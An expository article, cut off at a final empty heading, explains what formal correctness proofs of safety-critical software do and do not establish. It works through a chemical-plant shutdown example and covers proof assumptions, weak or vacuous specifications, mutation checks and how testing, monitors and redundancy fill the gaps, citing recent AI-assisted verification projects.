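# Testing, run-time checks and redundancy alongside correctness proofs in safety-critical software

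## What a correctness proof shows and where it can fail

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure people or do serious damage, such as the programs in aircraft controls, railway signals, medical devices and the emergency systems of chemical plants. Engineers have mostly relied on testing to find mistakes in it. For a small but growing share of programs, they can also produce a correctness proof, which is a mathematical argument that the program meets a precise statement of its requirements on every input the argument covers. A computer checks each step of the argument. Such a proof can rule out mistakes that no amount of testing could. But it depends on assumptions about the hardware, the surrounding code and the statement of requirements that it cannot confirm, so engineers still test proved software, check its behaviour while it runs, and install backups that can act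 if it fails.

Until recently, correctness proofs were rare because they took so much work. The best-known large example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of C code, and Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, puts the proofs about that code at around 165,000 lines. According to *Pre-QED* by Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), seL4 took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI has since made proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. More engineers and regulators will therefore have to judge systems that come with a valid proof, and the hard part will be working out what the proof does not establish.

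### The shutdown example

A chemical plant, for example, might have a vessel that becomes dangerous above a certain temperature. A sensor measures the temperature, a small computer reads the sensor ten times a second, and a valve cuts off the fuel when the computer commands it. The software must shut down the plant within one second of the temperature passing the limit. Such requirements are common in industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC 2022) illustrates its safety standard IEC 61508 with a valve that should open in two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar.

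To prove anything about the software, someone has to turn the requirement into a formula. Write r(t) for the reading that the computer takes at time t, in seconds, L for the limit, and S(u) for "the software issues the shutdown command at time u". The formula is then:

∀t ( r(t) > L → ∃u ( t ≤ u ≤ t + 1 and S(u) ) )

In words, whenever the reading is above the limit, the software issues the command within one second. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, which people can prove or test the program against. A demand is an occasion when the plant actually overheats and the software has to act. Demands may be years apart, so the software rarely has to issue the command.

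Engineers distinguish between faults and failures, though in everyday speech both are called "bugs". A fault is a defect in the system, such as a wrong comparison in the code or a worn contact in the sensor. A failure occurs when the system does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes how a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. For example, a mistake in the code that handles readings above the limit is present from installation, but the failure occurs when the first such reading arrives. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system complies with its written specification, which can itself contain the fault, but does not do what its users needed.

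### What a proof adds to tests

A test runs the program on a chosen input and uses an oracle to determine whether the output is right. Here the oracle could be a script that records when the reading passed L and checks that the command followed within a second.

Tests of this kind cover very few of the possible sequences of readings. If each reading is a whole number from 0 to 4,095, one minute of operation has 4,096 to the power 600 possible sequences, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Avižienis and colleagues call exhaustive testing generally impractical. Donaldson repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark from 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

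A proof covers all the sequences at once by reasoning about an arbitrary one. Suppose the program is a loop that reads the sensor, compares the reading with L, issues the command if the reading is higher, and waits for the next tick. The proof first shows that one pass through the loop finishes within 0.1 seconds, whatever the reading. If the reading is above L, the comparison is true and the program issues the command at most 0.1 seconds after the reading, well inside the deadline. This argument assumes nothing about the reading except that it is above L, so it holds for every such reading.

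Real programs also carry information from one pass to the next, such as a counter or a running average, and a bad value could make a later pass go wrong. The usual remedy is to prove an invariant, a property of the stored information that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. Induction then shows what no finite set of tests can, that the property holds at every pass, including the one that meets a demand after eleven years of quiet operation.

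Chlipala (2018) observes in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that people are unreliable judges of long mathematical arguments on paper. Researchers therefore write the proof in a fixed format, and a program called a proof checker decides whether each step follows from a small set of axioms and inference rules. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are widely used systems of this kind, and the small trusted core that makes the final check is called the kernel. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Donaldson notes that a language model can propose hundreds of wrong proofs and waste only time and computing power, provided the checker works correctly.

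### Where a proved system can still fail

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish two claims that people often merge: a proof, which is a deduction about a formal model of a system, and a claim that the installed system is safe, which needs evidence from the physical world. If a proof is valid, an accident can show only that the model did not fit the system. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system: the compiler, the language runtime, the hardware, the checker and the models of them. According to Lim and colleagues, Claude's library proofs depend on the statement of the theorem, the model of the environment and the proof checker. A fault in any of these can make a proved system fail.

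The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The formula for the plant contains the reading r(t) but not the vessel's true temperature. If the limit is 200 degrees and the sensor sticks at 180, the reading never passes the limit, the software issues no command, and the vessel overheats, yet the theorem remains true. A program that issues the shutdown command continuously also satisfies the formula, because no clause forbids a shutdown at a normal temperature. Finally, the deadline applies to the command, but the danger depends on when the fuel stops. If the command comes after 0.9 seconds and the valve needs another 0.4 to close, the fuel stops after 1.3 seconds.

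Lim and colleagues built a small example of a sound proof that misses a fault. A library function hands out data in chunks. The theorem covers a program that opens the data, reads once and closes it, and it holds for every input up to 64 megabytes. But a program that asks twice for 40 bytes from data 64 bytes long receives 16 bytes from beyond the end. The equivalent for the plant would be a theorem about the first demand after start-up and a fault that appears on the second.

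Chlipala argues that proving even a modest property of a program rules out the most common security holes. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, gives an attacker so much power that almost no theorem about the program's output would hold if one could occur. This is a good reason to prove at least something, but the proof rules out these holes only in the uses that the theorem covers, as the two-read example shows. It also doesn't help with the stuck sensor, where the code does exactly what its programmers intended.

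The environment can differ from the model even when the specification is right. Most proofs are about the source code, but the plant runs machine code that a compiler produced. If a compiler error removes the comparison with L, the installed software never issues the command, even though the proof of the source code is correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and proved, lists this among the remaining risks because the compiler is not verified. Claude's library proofs are about the machine code itself, which avoids this problem, but they rely on a mathematical model of the processor. Hardware can depart from any such model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply.

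Finally, the checker may accept a bad proof. The shutdown program could then compare the reading with the wrong limit and still be certified correct. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent second checker both accepted a forged proof. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, traces this to a flaw that Lean's developers have since fixed. The seL4 developers still consider wrong assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the checker.

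Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof is still useful in practice because reviewers can stop reading most of the code and concentrate on the assumptions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists three questions for reviewers: whether the formal specification is the right one, whether the proved properties are the right set for the code, and what trust assumptions the results rely on. Reviewers can ignore the proofs and all the intermediate steps.

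### What the other layers can catch

Testing exercises the real system, so it can find faults in parts that the proof doesn't cover. A technician who heats the sensor and times the fuel cut-off is running the compiled code on the actual processor, with the real valve attached, and would notice both the missing comparison and the slow valve. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million runs on generated inputs found no memory faults in the proved code but one in the language runtime beneath it. However, the faults a test reveals depend on its oracle, the means of judging whether a result is correct. A script that only compares command times with the formula would pass the slow valve, because its oracle comes from the same specification as the proof.

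A run-time check responds to the situation that has arisen, so its designer need not foresee every sequence of events that leads there. One such check is a monitor, a simple component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or takes over when a stated property is about to be broken. On the plant, a monitor could compare two temperature sensors, or raise an alarm when a reading has not changed for ten minutes while the burner is on. Either would expose the sensor stuck at 180. Someone must still have thought of the property to watch, and the alarm must come early enough for a shutdown to help.

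Redundancy protects against the failure of a component. The plant could have a second sensor, computer and valve, so that either set can cut off the fuel. Each set is called a channel because it can perform the safety function on its own. If one channel fails, this does no harm as long as the other works, which depends heavily on why the first one failed.

### Random hardware faults and design faults

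*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions of random and systematic failure in IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the equipment. Engineers cannot predict when a given sensor will fail, but they can estimate with reasonable accuracy how often sensors of that type do. The standard classes every other failure as systematic. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, such as an error in the specification or the code, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. A software fault therefore remains if the computer is replaced with a new one running the same program. The standard also states that nobody can accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures.

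Identical copies protect well against wear. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken when a demand comes, and they break independently, the chance that both are broken is 1 in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to design faults, because two computers running the same program on the same readings produce the same error at the same moment. When a single cause makes several channels fail together like this, it is called a common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend identical channels for physical faults and separately designed channels for design faults that can be reliably reproduced. They make an exception for elusive design faults, which appear only under conditions that are hard to recreate, because going back and running the same program again may succeed.

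The stuck sensor involves both kinds of fault. The sensor jams because of wear, so a second sensor of the same make is a sensible precaution. But the software accepts a frozen reading hour after hour because of a design fault, which every copy of the software shares. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists incorrect or incomplete sensor inputs among the circumstances in which systematic faults cause a system to fail.

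| Fault | Proof | Testing | Run-time checks | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program breaks its specification | Rules it out | Finds it on the inputs tried | Catch it if they cover the broken property | Helps if the designs differ |
| Specification is wrong or incomplete | No help | Needs an oracle from outside the specification | Help if someone thought of the missing property | Needs a channel with its own specification |
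| Compiler or surrounding code is faulty | Helps only where the proof extends to that code | Finds it on the inputs tried | Often catch it | Needs different tools and code |
| Checker accepts a bad proof | No help | Finds the false result on the inputs tried | Catch it if they cover the broken property | Helps if the designs differ |
| Hardware wears out | No help | Finds it only once the part has broken | Often catch it | Identical copies usually suffice |

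Little evidence exists on how often each kind of fault causes accidents. IEC's overview draws on an older study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators traced 44 percent of them mainly to the specification, 20 percent to changes after the system entered service, 15 percent to operation and maintenance, and 6 percent to installation. A proof that a program meets its specification mainly addresses faults in design and implementation, which were the main cause of the remaining 15 percent, or about five incidents. The sample is small and is weak evidence about modern software, let alone proved software.

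## Listing the proof's assumptions and checking the specification

Before anyone relies on a proved program, someone has to list the proof's assumptions, both the conditions stated in the theorem and the parts of the trusted base that the theorem assumes are correct. The specification then needs its own checks.

### Reading the theorem

The final theorem will use names such as "valid input" or "safe state", and the reviewer has to check the definition of each name because it may contain further conditions. Lean and Rocq also have commands that print the axioms a theorem depends on, including any steps left unproved.

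The reviewer also needs to know what object the theorem is about. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the exact properties and object verified instead of calling software "formally verified". The object may be source code, compiled code, or only a simplified model that a person or an AI wrote after reading the code. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how researchers asked Claude to model part of Etcd, a database that several servers keep synchronized. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored near 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the real program.

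For the shutdown program, suppose the theorem is about the source code and reads as follows when written out in full:

*For every sequence of readings between 0 and 4,095, if the program starts in its initial state, if a new pass of the loop begins every 0.1 seconds, and if nothing except the program writes to its memory, then whenever r(t) > L the program issues the shutdown command within one second.*

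The reviewer marks the range of readings, the initial state, the timing and the protected memory. The symbol L also needs a look. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree, a limit of 200 degrees means that L must be 2,000. After that, the reviewer follows the signal from the sensor to the valve and the code from the programmer's screen to the processor, and adds whatever the theorem leaves out. The result might begin like this:

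| Assumption | What could make it false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass begins every 0.1 seconds | Another task occupies the processor | Measure the gaps between passes under full load |
| Nothing else writes to the program's memory | A faulty network driver | Prove the isolation, or give the program its own computer |
| r(t) is a fresh reading | The driver repeats the last value when the sensor stops answering | Unplug the sensor and see what the program receives |
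| L is 2,000 on the installed device | Someone edits a settings file | Read the value back from the device |
| The compiled code behaves like the source | A compiler error | Prove the compiled code, or test it |
| The processor matches its model | A design flaw or a flipped bit | Self-tests and a second computer |
| The checker accepted only valid steps | A flaw in the checker, or a script that misreads its output | Use a second checker, and submit a false theorem to see whether it fails |

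Each row needs an owner as well as a check, because some of these assumptions can stop being true after installation. For example, if a technician replaces the sensor with one that reports whole degrees, L will be wrong by a factor of ten even though the proved program has not changed.

### What published lists contain

The seL4 developers publish such a list for their operating-system kernel. They assume that its short stretches of assembly code are correct, that the code that starts the machine leaves the kernel in the right initial state, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware properly. They also assume that no device overwrites the kernel through direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards write to memory without going through the processor. The plant's designers would have to take this last assumption seriously, because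 a misbehaving network card could change L even if all the proved code worked as intended. The proofs also cover only certain processors and build settings, so they no longer apply if a team switches on an unproved option.

CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. The theorem applies only if the compiler finishes successfully and the source program never does anything whose effect the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The proof of the shutdown program therefore has to rule out undefined behaviour before anyone can combine it with the proof of the compiler.

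Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for everything else that could make the compiler wrong. CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Coq, now called Rocq. A tool translates that code into OCaml, and the developers link the result with handwritten OCaml code. The trusted base therefore includes the translation tool and the OCaml compiler. It also includes the mathematical models of C and of the processor's instructions.

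An axiom can be contradictory, or it can be consistent but fail to match the external code. In one of Monniaux and Boulmé's examples of a contradiction, a typing mistake introduces a natural number smaller than 0. No such number exists, so anything can be proved from the axiom. Their remedy is to prove that at least one value satisfies the axiom. A mismatch with the code can arise because a mathematical function always returns the same value for the same argument, while a function in a program may not. Monniaux and Boulmé define an external function that counts its own calls. The proof system proves that two successive calls return the same number, although the running program returns different ones.

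The shutdown program could contain the same mistake. Suppose it reads the sensor once to check that the value is plausible, then reads it again to compare with L. If the proof treats the sensor as a mathematical function, the two readings are equal by definition, but in the real plant the second may be a glitch that the program hasn't checked for plausibility.

Monniaux and Boulmé repeat an estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they think CompCert is very unlikely to depend on one by accident. The mistake would have to look harmless to people reading the code and affect the compiled program so rarely that tests missed it. This argument is weaker when an AI searches for proofs and will try anything the checker accepts. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model exploited a bug in the kernel.

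Most of the errors found in CompCert have been in parts the proof doesn't cover. Random testing with the Csmith tool found bugs in the unproved front end and none in the proved optimisation passes. Monniaux and Boulmé also say that machine instructions, and the conventions compiled functions use to pass values to each other, are hard to model correctly.

It is easy to leave tools that aren't installed on the final machine off the list of a proof's assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation includes them in its account of the proofs for SP1, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Besides the official specification of the RISC-V processor, the theorem statements and the axioms, the account lists the software that translates the processor specification and SP1's own rules into Lean. If that software made an error, the proof could be valid but would not apply to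 the actual specification or rules.

### Which assumptions turned out to be false

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on broken assumptions. The team examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They read the code, disturbed the network and the disk while the programs ran, and looked for bugs known from similar unproved systems. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer (the thin code that connects the proved part to the operating system and its libraries), two in specifications and three in verification tools.

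| Assumption | What happened instead | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| One network read returns a whole request | A partial request crashed Verdi's server | 1 |
| Text from users contains no special characters | A user could hide extra commands inside one request to Verdi | 1 |
| The network never repeats or loses a message | Chapar applied old updates again, or never showed new ones | 2 |
| A message that fails to send leaves nothing behind | Part of an oversized message joined the next one and corrupted Chapar's data | 1 |
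| A crash cannot interrupt an update to the disk | Verdi's server could not restart, or lost data | 2 |
| A file that will not open does not exist | After a temporary error, Verdi's server ignored its saved data | 1 |
| Messages and working memory have no size limit | Verdi's servers crashed or stopped responding | 3 |
| The specification covers all the program's duties | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out each request only once | 1 |
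| A check in an example program tests the right value | Chapar's check was always true | 1 |
| The verification tools run and report every failure | IronFleet's tools could accept incorrect programs | 3 |

One of the size-limit bugs occurred in code generated from the proved part. A recursive function used a little more memory for each missing log entry, and it ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function had been proved to compute the right answer, but the proof did not cover memory use.

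The errors in the tools were simple but serious. IronFleet's build program searched the verifier's output for the line that gave the number of errors, found zero, and stopped before the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. It could therefore approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. This is why the shutdown list includes submitting a false theorem, which takes a minute and tests the whole chain of tools.

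Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another. In four widely used systems without proofs, one year of bug reports contained 12 protocol errors, though the comparison is loose because those systems had far more features and users. The bugs the researchers did find in the proved systems clustered in a few hundred lines at the edges of the proved code, a tiny part of the trusted base. They found none in the operating system or the core of a verifier, but they looked less closely there and may have missed some. In the shutdown program, the sensor driver and the code that sends the command to the valve are at the edges of the proved code, so they deserve attention first.

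### Theorems about compiled programs

The proofs that Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries are a good example of why a proof's assumptions need careful reading. Anthropic and the company Theorem published them in October 2026. The work began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. Each test is a short program, often called a harness, that passes a block of bytes to the library. The test fails if the harness crashes, misuses memory or fails an assertion, which is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to be true.

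Such a test already contains most of a theorem, because it specifies the program to run, the form of the input and the events that count as failures. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how the project automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure.

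According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the results apply to 239 fuzz-test harnesses running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. These limits matter to anyone who uses the libraries. The theorems don't cover functions that no harness calls. A library that reads a file wrongly but exits normally still satisfies its theorem, unless the harness contains an assertion about the result. Most servers and desktop computers don't have RISC-V processors, so their users run different compiled code, which a different part of the compiler generated.

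Trying to prove the programs correct also exposed bugs. If some input crashes a program, the theorem is false, so the prover gets stuck at a step it cannot prove, for example that a length never exceeds the size of a buffer. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction. The parts for a reviewer to read are the harness, the definition of a failure and the two models.

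Proving compiled code correct removes both the compiler and the mathematical model of the source language from the list of assumptions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one processor model can then be used for programs from many compilers and languages, including handwritten machine code. Leip's project concerns x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V.

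In exchange, the reviewer has to trust a model of the processor and, for an ordinary Linux program, a model of how Linux starts the program and answers its requests. Keles considers this trusted part still huge. A processor model is reusable, and people can test it against real chips, so they have a good chance of finding an error in it. The proof, however, covers only one particular file. If the plant's engineers recompile the shutdown program with a different setting, they need a new proof for the resulting file. They should also confirm that the file on the device is identical to the proved one, for instance by comparing checksums.

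Google DeepMind applied AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs, to a stronger property in November 2026. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that the agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. They report a proof of over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The theorem rules out a program that sends every message unencrypted, which a no-crash theorem could allow. Its scope is narrower, however, because it covers a harness for sessions and messages between two people and leaves out the rest of Signal's library. A user of the app also depends on the code around that harness, including the code that displays the message after decryption.

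### A specification that is true and too weak

The theorems about the libraries and about Signal differ mainly in how much they require. A compressor shows how easily a specification can require too little. A natural property to prove is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a program in which both functions return their input unchanged satisfies it without saving any space. The proved compression library lean-zip has a similar theorem.

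The specification cannot be repaired by requiring that the compressed file always be shorter, because no program can do this. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 files with fewer bits, counting the empty one. If every file of n bits became shorter, at least two would share a compressed version, and the decompressor could not recover both.

Requiring a standard format is a better idea. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib format conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines it. Requiring a compressor to produce valid zlib data prevents it from returning its input unchanged, because an arbitrary file is not valid zlib data. But the format allows uncompressed blocks, so a compressor that stores everything uncompressed would still conform. The specification also needs to constrain size, for example by limiting how much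 any file may grow and requiring that a million identical bytes shrink to fewer than 10,000. How well the program compresses ordinary documents then has to be measured.

### Checking that the theorem is not empty

At the extreme, a specification can be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications written by language models, describes two causes. Either no input can meet the precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, or every output meets the postcondition, which states what must be true of the output.

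A wrong unit could make the shutdown theorem trivially true. If someone enters the limit in hundredths of a degree, L becomes 20,000, but the readings never exceed 4,095. The condition r(t) > L is then never true, so the formula holds even for a program that does nothing.

Tolmach and Klaus repeat an example from a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The system was given a deliberately wrong step, that 3ˣ = 5 implies 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct result is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The system translated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible, which made the false conclusion provable.

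A simple check is to replace the conclusion with something that should be unprovable. *KaPilot* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing Rust specifications, adds the postcondition "false" after a successful verification. The verifier should then fail. If it still succeeds, the original success is no evidence that the program is correct. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a related check for mathematical theorems, replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder to see whether the same proof still goes through. A theorem about the Fresnel integrals, functions that appear in optics, prompted this check. Its formal statement appeared faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other.

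In the plant example, the check replaces "the program issues the shutdown command within one second" with "false". If L is 20,000, the altered theorem can still be proved, which exposes the mistake. A reviewer can also ask for a concrete case that meets every condition, such as readings that climb from 1,900 to 2,100.

One such case proves only that the theorem covers at least one situation. Suppose the theorem also assumed that the reading never rises by more than 5 between passes. A slow climb would satisfy this, but the theorem would not cover an explosion or a loose wire that makes the reading jump. The reviewer should therefore check the assumptions against a list of the dangerous situations to make sure they allow each one.

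### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation is another way to find out what a specification requires. It involves deliberately introducing a fault into the program and trying to prove the program correct again. If the faulty program does something unacceptable and can still be proved correct, the specification lacks a requirement.

Fonseca and colleagues checked IronFleet's specification by changing the program and verifying it again. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, so a request to add one to a counter took effect only once even if it was sent twice. They disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then built a tool that makes such changes at random by altering conditions, blocking updates to stored data, or removing whole statements. When restricted to particular functions, the tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on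 average to find the problem again, depending on the function.

IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They had known that their specification omitted the feature, but they thought the application running on the server could handle repeats, and they added a comment saying so. Mutation was still useful here, because a programmer building on IronFleet could easily have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

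For the shutdown program, four changes are enough to find the gap already noted, that nothing forbids a needless shutdown, and one more:

| Change to the program | Can it still satisfy the formula? | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reading with L + 50 | No | None |
| Wait 1.5 seconds before issuing the command | No | None |
| Issue the command on every pass | Yes | No shutdown without a reason |
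| Issue the command and withdraw it on alternate passes | Yes | The command must stay on |

The last program would open and close the fuel valve five times a second during an emergency. To exclude it, let S(u) now mean that the shutdown command is on at time u. The engineers could then prove two formulas in place of the original one:

∀t ( r(t) > L → ∃u ( t ≤ u ≤ t + 1 and ∀v ( v ≥ u → S(v) ) ) )

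∀u ( S(u) → ∃t ( t ≤ u and r(t) > L ) )

The first requires the command to turn on within a second of a reading above the limit, and to stay on. (A real plant would also need a rule for resetting it.) The second allows the command to be on only if some earlier reading was above the limit.

If a mutation only removes a line that writes to a log, the proof should still succeed. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the specification rules out the mutated code, since many proofs break when a programmer merely reorganises the code. The prover has to attempt a new proof, and even then it may fail to find one that exists. A failed proof is therefore much weaker evidence about the specification than a proof that still succeeds after a harmful mutation.

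### Running the specification

Engineers can also test a specification by running it on examples. They write down examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, preferably without looking at the specification, and a script evaluates the specification on each one. The specification should accept all the acceptable examples and reject all the unacceptable ones.

For the plant, an example is a log of readings and commands. One log might show a reading frozen at 1,800 for ten minutes while the burner is on, followed by a shutdown. The engineers mark this log as good, because a frozen sensor may hide the fact that the vessel is overheating. The script rejects it because the second formula forbids a shutdown when no reading has passed L. That formula was meant to prevent needless shutdowns, but it also forbids this sensible precaution, so it needs an exception for a failed sensor. Examples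 make this sort of conflict much easier to see than it is in the formulas.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used checks of this kind to measure how much a successful verification is worth when an AI writes the program, the specification and the proof. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their first experiment, they reproduced another team's method for generating Dafny programs and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming exercises.

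| Collection | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Around nine in ten accepted programs therefore had no statement about what their output should be. The verifier had established that they were well formed and would terminate, but not that they solved the problem. This is probably because the original method's example prompt had no postcondition either. It contained tests that Dafny assumes will pass during verification and checks only when the program runs. The results in the last column are less bad than they look, because a good postcondition also fails that check if it doesn't refer to a separate specification.

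In the second experiment, the team used its own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't mention the specification. The specification itself can still be too weak. In one of the paper's small examples, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

The team then ran hidden tests on the fully verified programs. Of 1,080 programs for one collection of exercises, 124 (11.5 percent) failed. Of 1,545 for a second collection, 229 (14.8 percent) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests, so these totals are not an exact count of bad specifications.

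In the second collection, 1,316 programs were fully verified and also passed the hidden tests. The researchers turned these programs' postconditions into executable checks, tried them on correct and incorrect outputs, and compared the preconditions with reference versions. Only 535 programs, or 41 percent, passed all of these checks. In many cases, the program worked but the theorem proved about it was weaker than the intended one or different from it. That would matter once someone changed the program and relied on the proof to catch mistakes. The exercises are short puzzles, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or to industrial code.

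Specifications that people have reviewed can still be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing proved programs in Lean, and judged the reference specifications arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. Having a language model review the specification helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who did not write the specification build its tests. At the plant, these could be the engineers who know how the vessel and its sensors behave, even if they have never read a formal proof.

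## Testing software that has been proved correct

Once a theorem covers the comparison and the loop in the shutdown program, the engineers will probably learn very little from running that code on another thousand readings at a desk. They should aim most of their tests at the parts the theorem assumes work correctly: the driver that reads the sensor, the code that sends the command, the compiler, the processor, the sensor and the valve.

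### Where to aim the tests

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries presented as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that some of the library has no proof yet and that handwritten, unproved code surrounds some of the proved parts. Testers need to know which functions have been proved and which have not.

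The most useful inputs at the boundary are the extreme values that the theorem allows and the first ones it excludes. For the shutdown program, the allowed inputs are readings of 0, 4,095 and exactly L, and the excluded inputs are a reading of 4,096 and a missing reading.

It is still worth running some tests on proved code, because they take little effort and a failure is unusually informative. A failure means that the specification, the proof checker, the compiler or the hardware is wrong, or that someone installed a different version from the one that was proved.

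### The oracle problem

Software testers can easily generate a million inputs, but deciding whether the outputs are right is much harder. They call this the oracle problem. Donaldson met an extreme form of it in compilers for graphics code. Graphics languages deliberately specify arithmetic precision loosely to suit many different chips, so a program has no single correct image.

A formal specification solves much of the problem if a computer can evaluate it. The tester generates inputs that satisfy the precondition, runs the program and evaluates the postcondition on the result. This reverses the approach of Lim and colleagues, who turned existing tests into theorems. The script that checks the plant's command times uses its specification as an oracle in this way. If its log stops half a second after a reading passes L, the script cannot determine whether the run passed. The stronger formula,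 which requires the command to stay on, is even harder to check, because a log can show that it was violated but never that it was satisfied.

This oracle works well for testing the compiled code, the driver and the processor, but not for testing the specification itself, as with the slow valve. The engineers could get an independent oracle by putting a separate thermometer in the vessel and a meter on the fuel line, and judging the test by the measured temperature and fuel flow.

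Testers without a full specification can check a relation between several outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. In Donaldson's database example, one query selects every row of a table. Three more select the rows where column c is greater than 5, the rows where it is not, and the rows where the comparison has no answer because c is missing. Each row belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the three results combined should match the first query's result, whatever the table contains.

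For the shutdown program, testers could replay a recorded sequence with every reading raised by 10. The shutdown command should come no later than in the original run. This test would expose a filter that discards high readings as implausible, but not a value of L that is ten times too large, because the relation does not depend on L.

| Method | Oracle | Gap it covers best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
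| Fuzzing | A crash or an invalid memory access | Unproved code and the language runtime | Wrong answers that crash nothing |
| Property-based testing: check a stated property on generated inputs | The property | Unproved code, and theorems that nobody has proved yet | Anything the property leaves out |
| Differential testing: give two implementations the same input | Disagreement between them | Compilers, translations and specifications | Mistakes that both share |
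| Fault injection: break something on purpose | The response that the safety requirements demand | Assumptions about hardware and environment | Faults that nobody thought of injecting |
| Tests on the target hardware | Physical measurement | Timing, wiring, sensors and valves | Rare conditions, because each test is slow |

### Fuzzing a proved compression library

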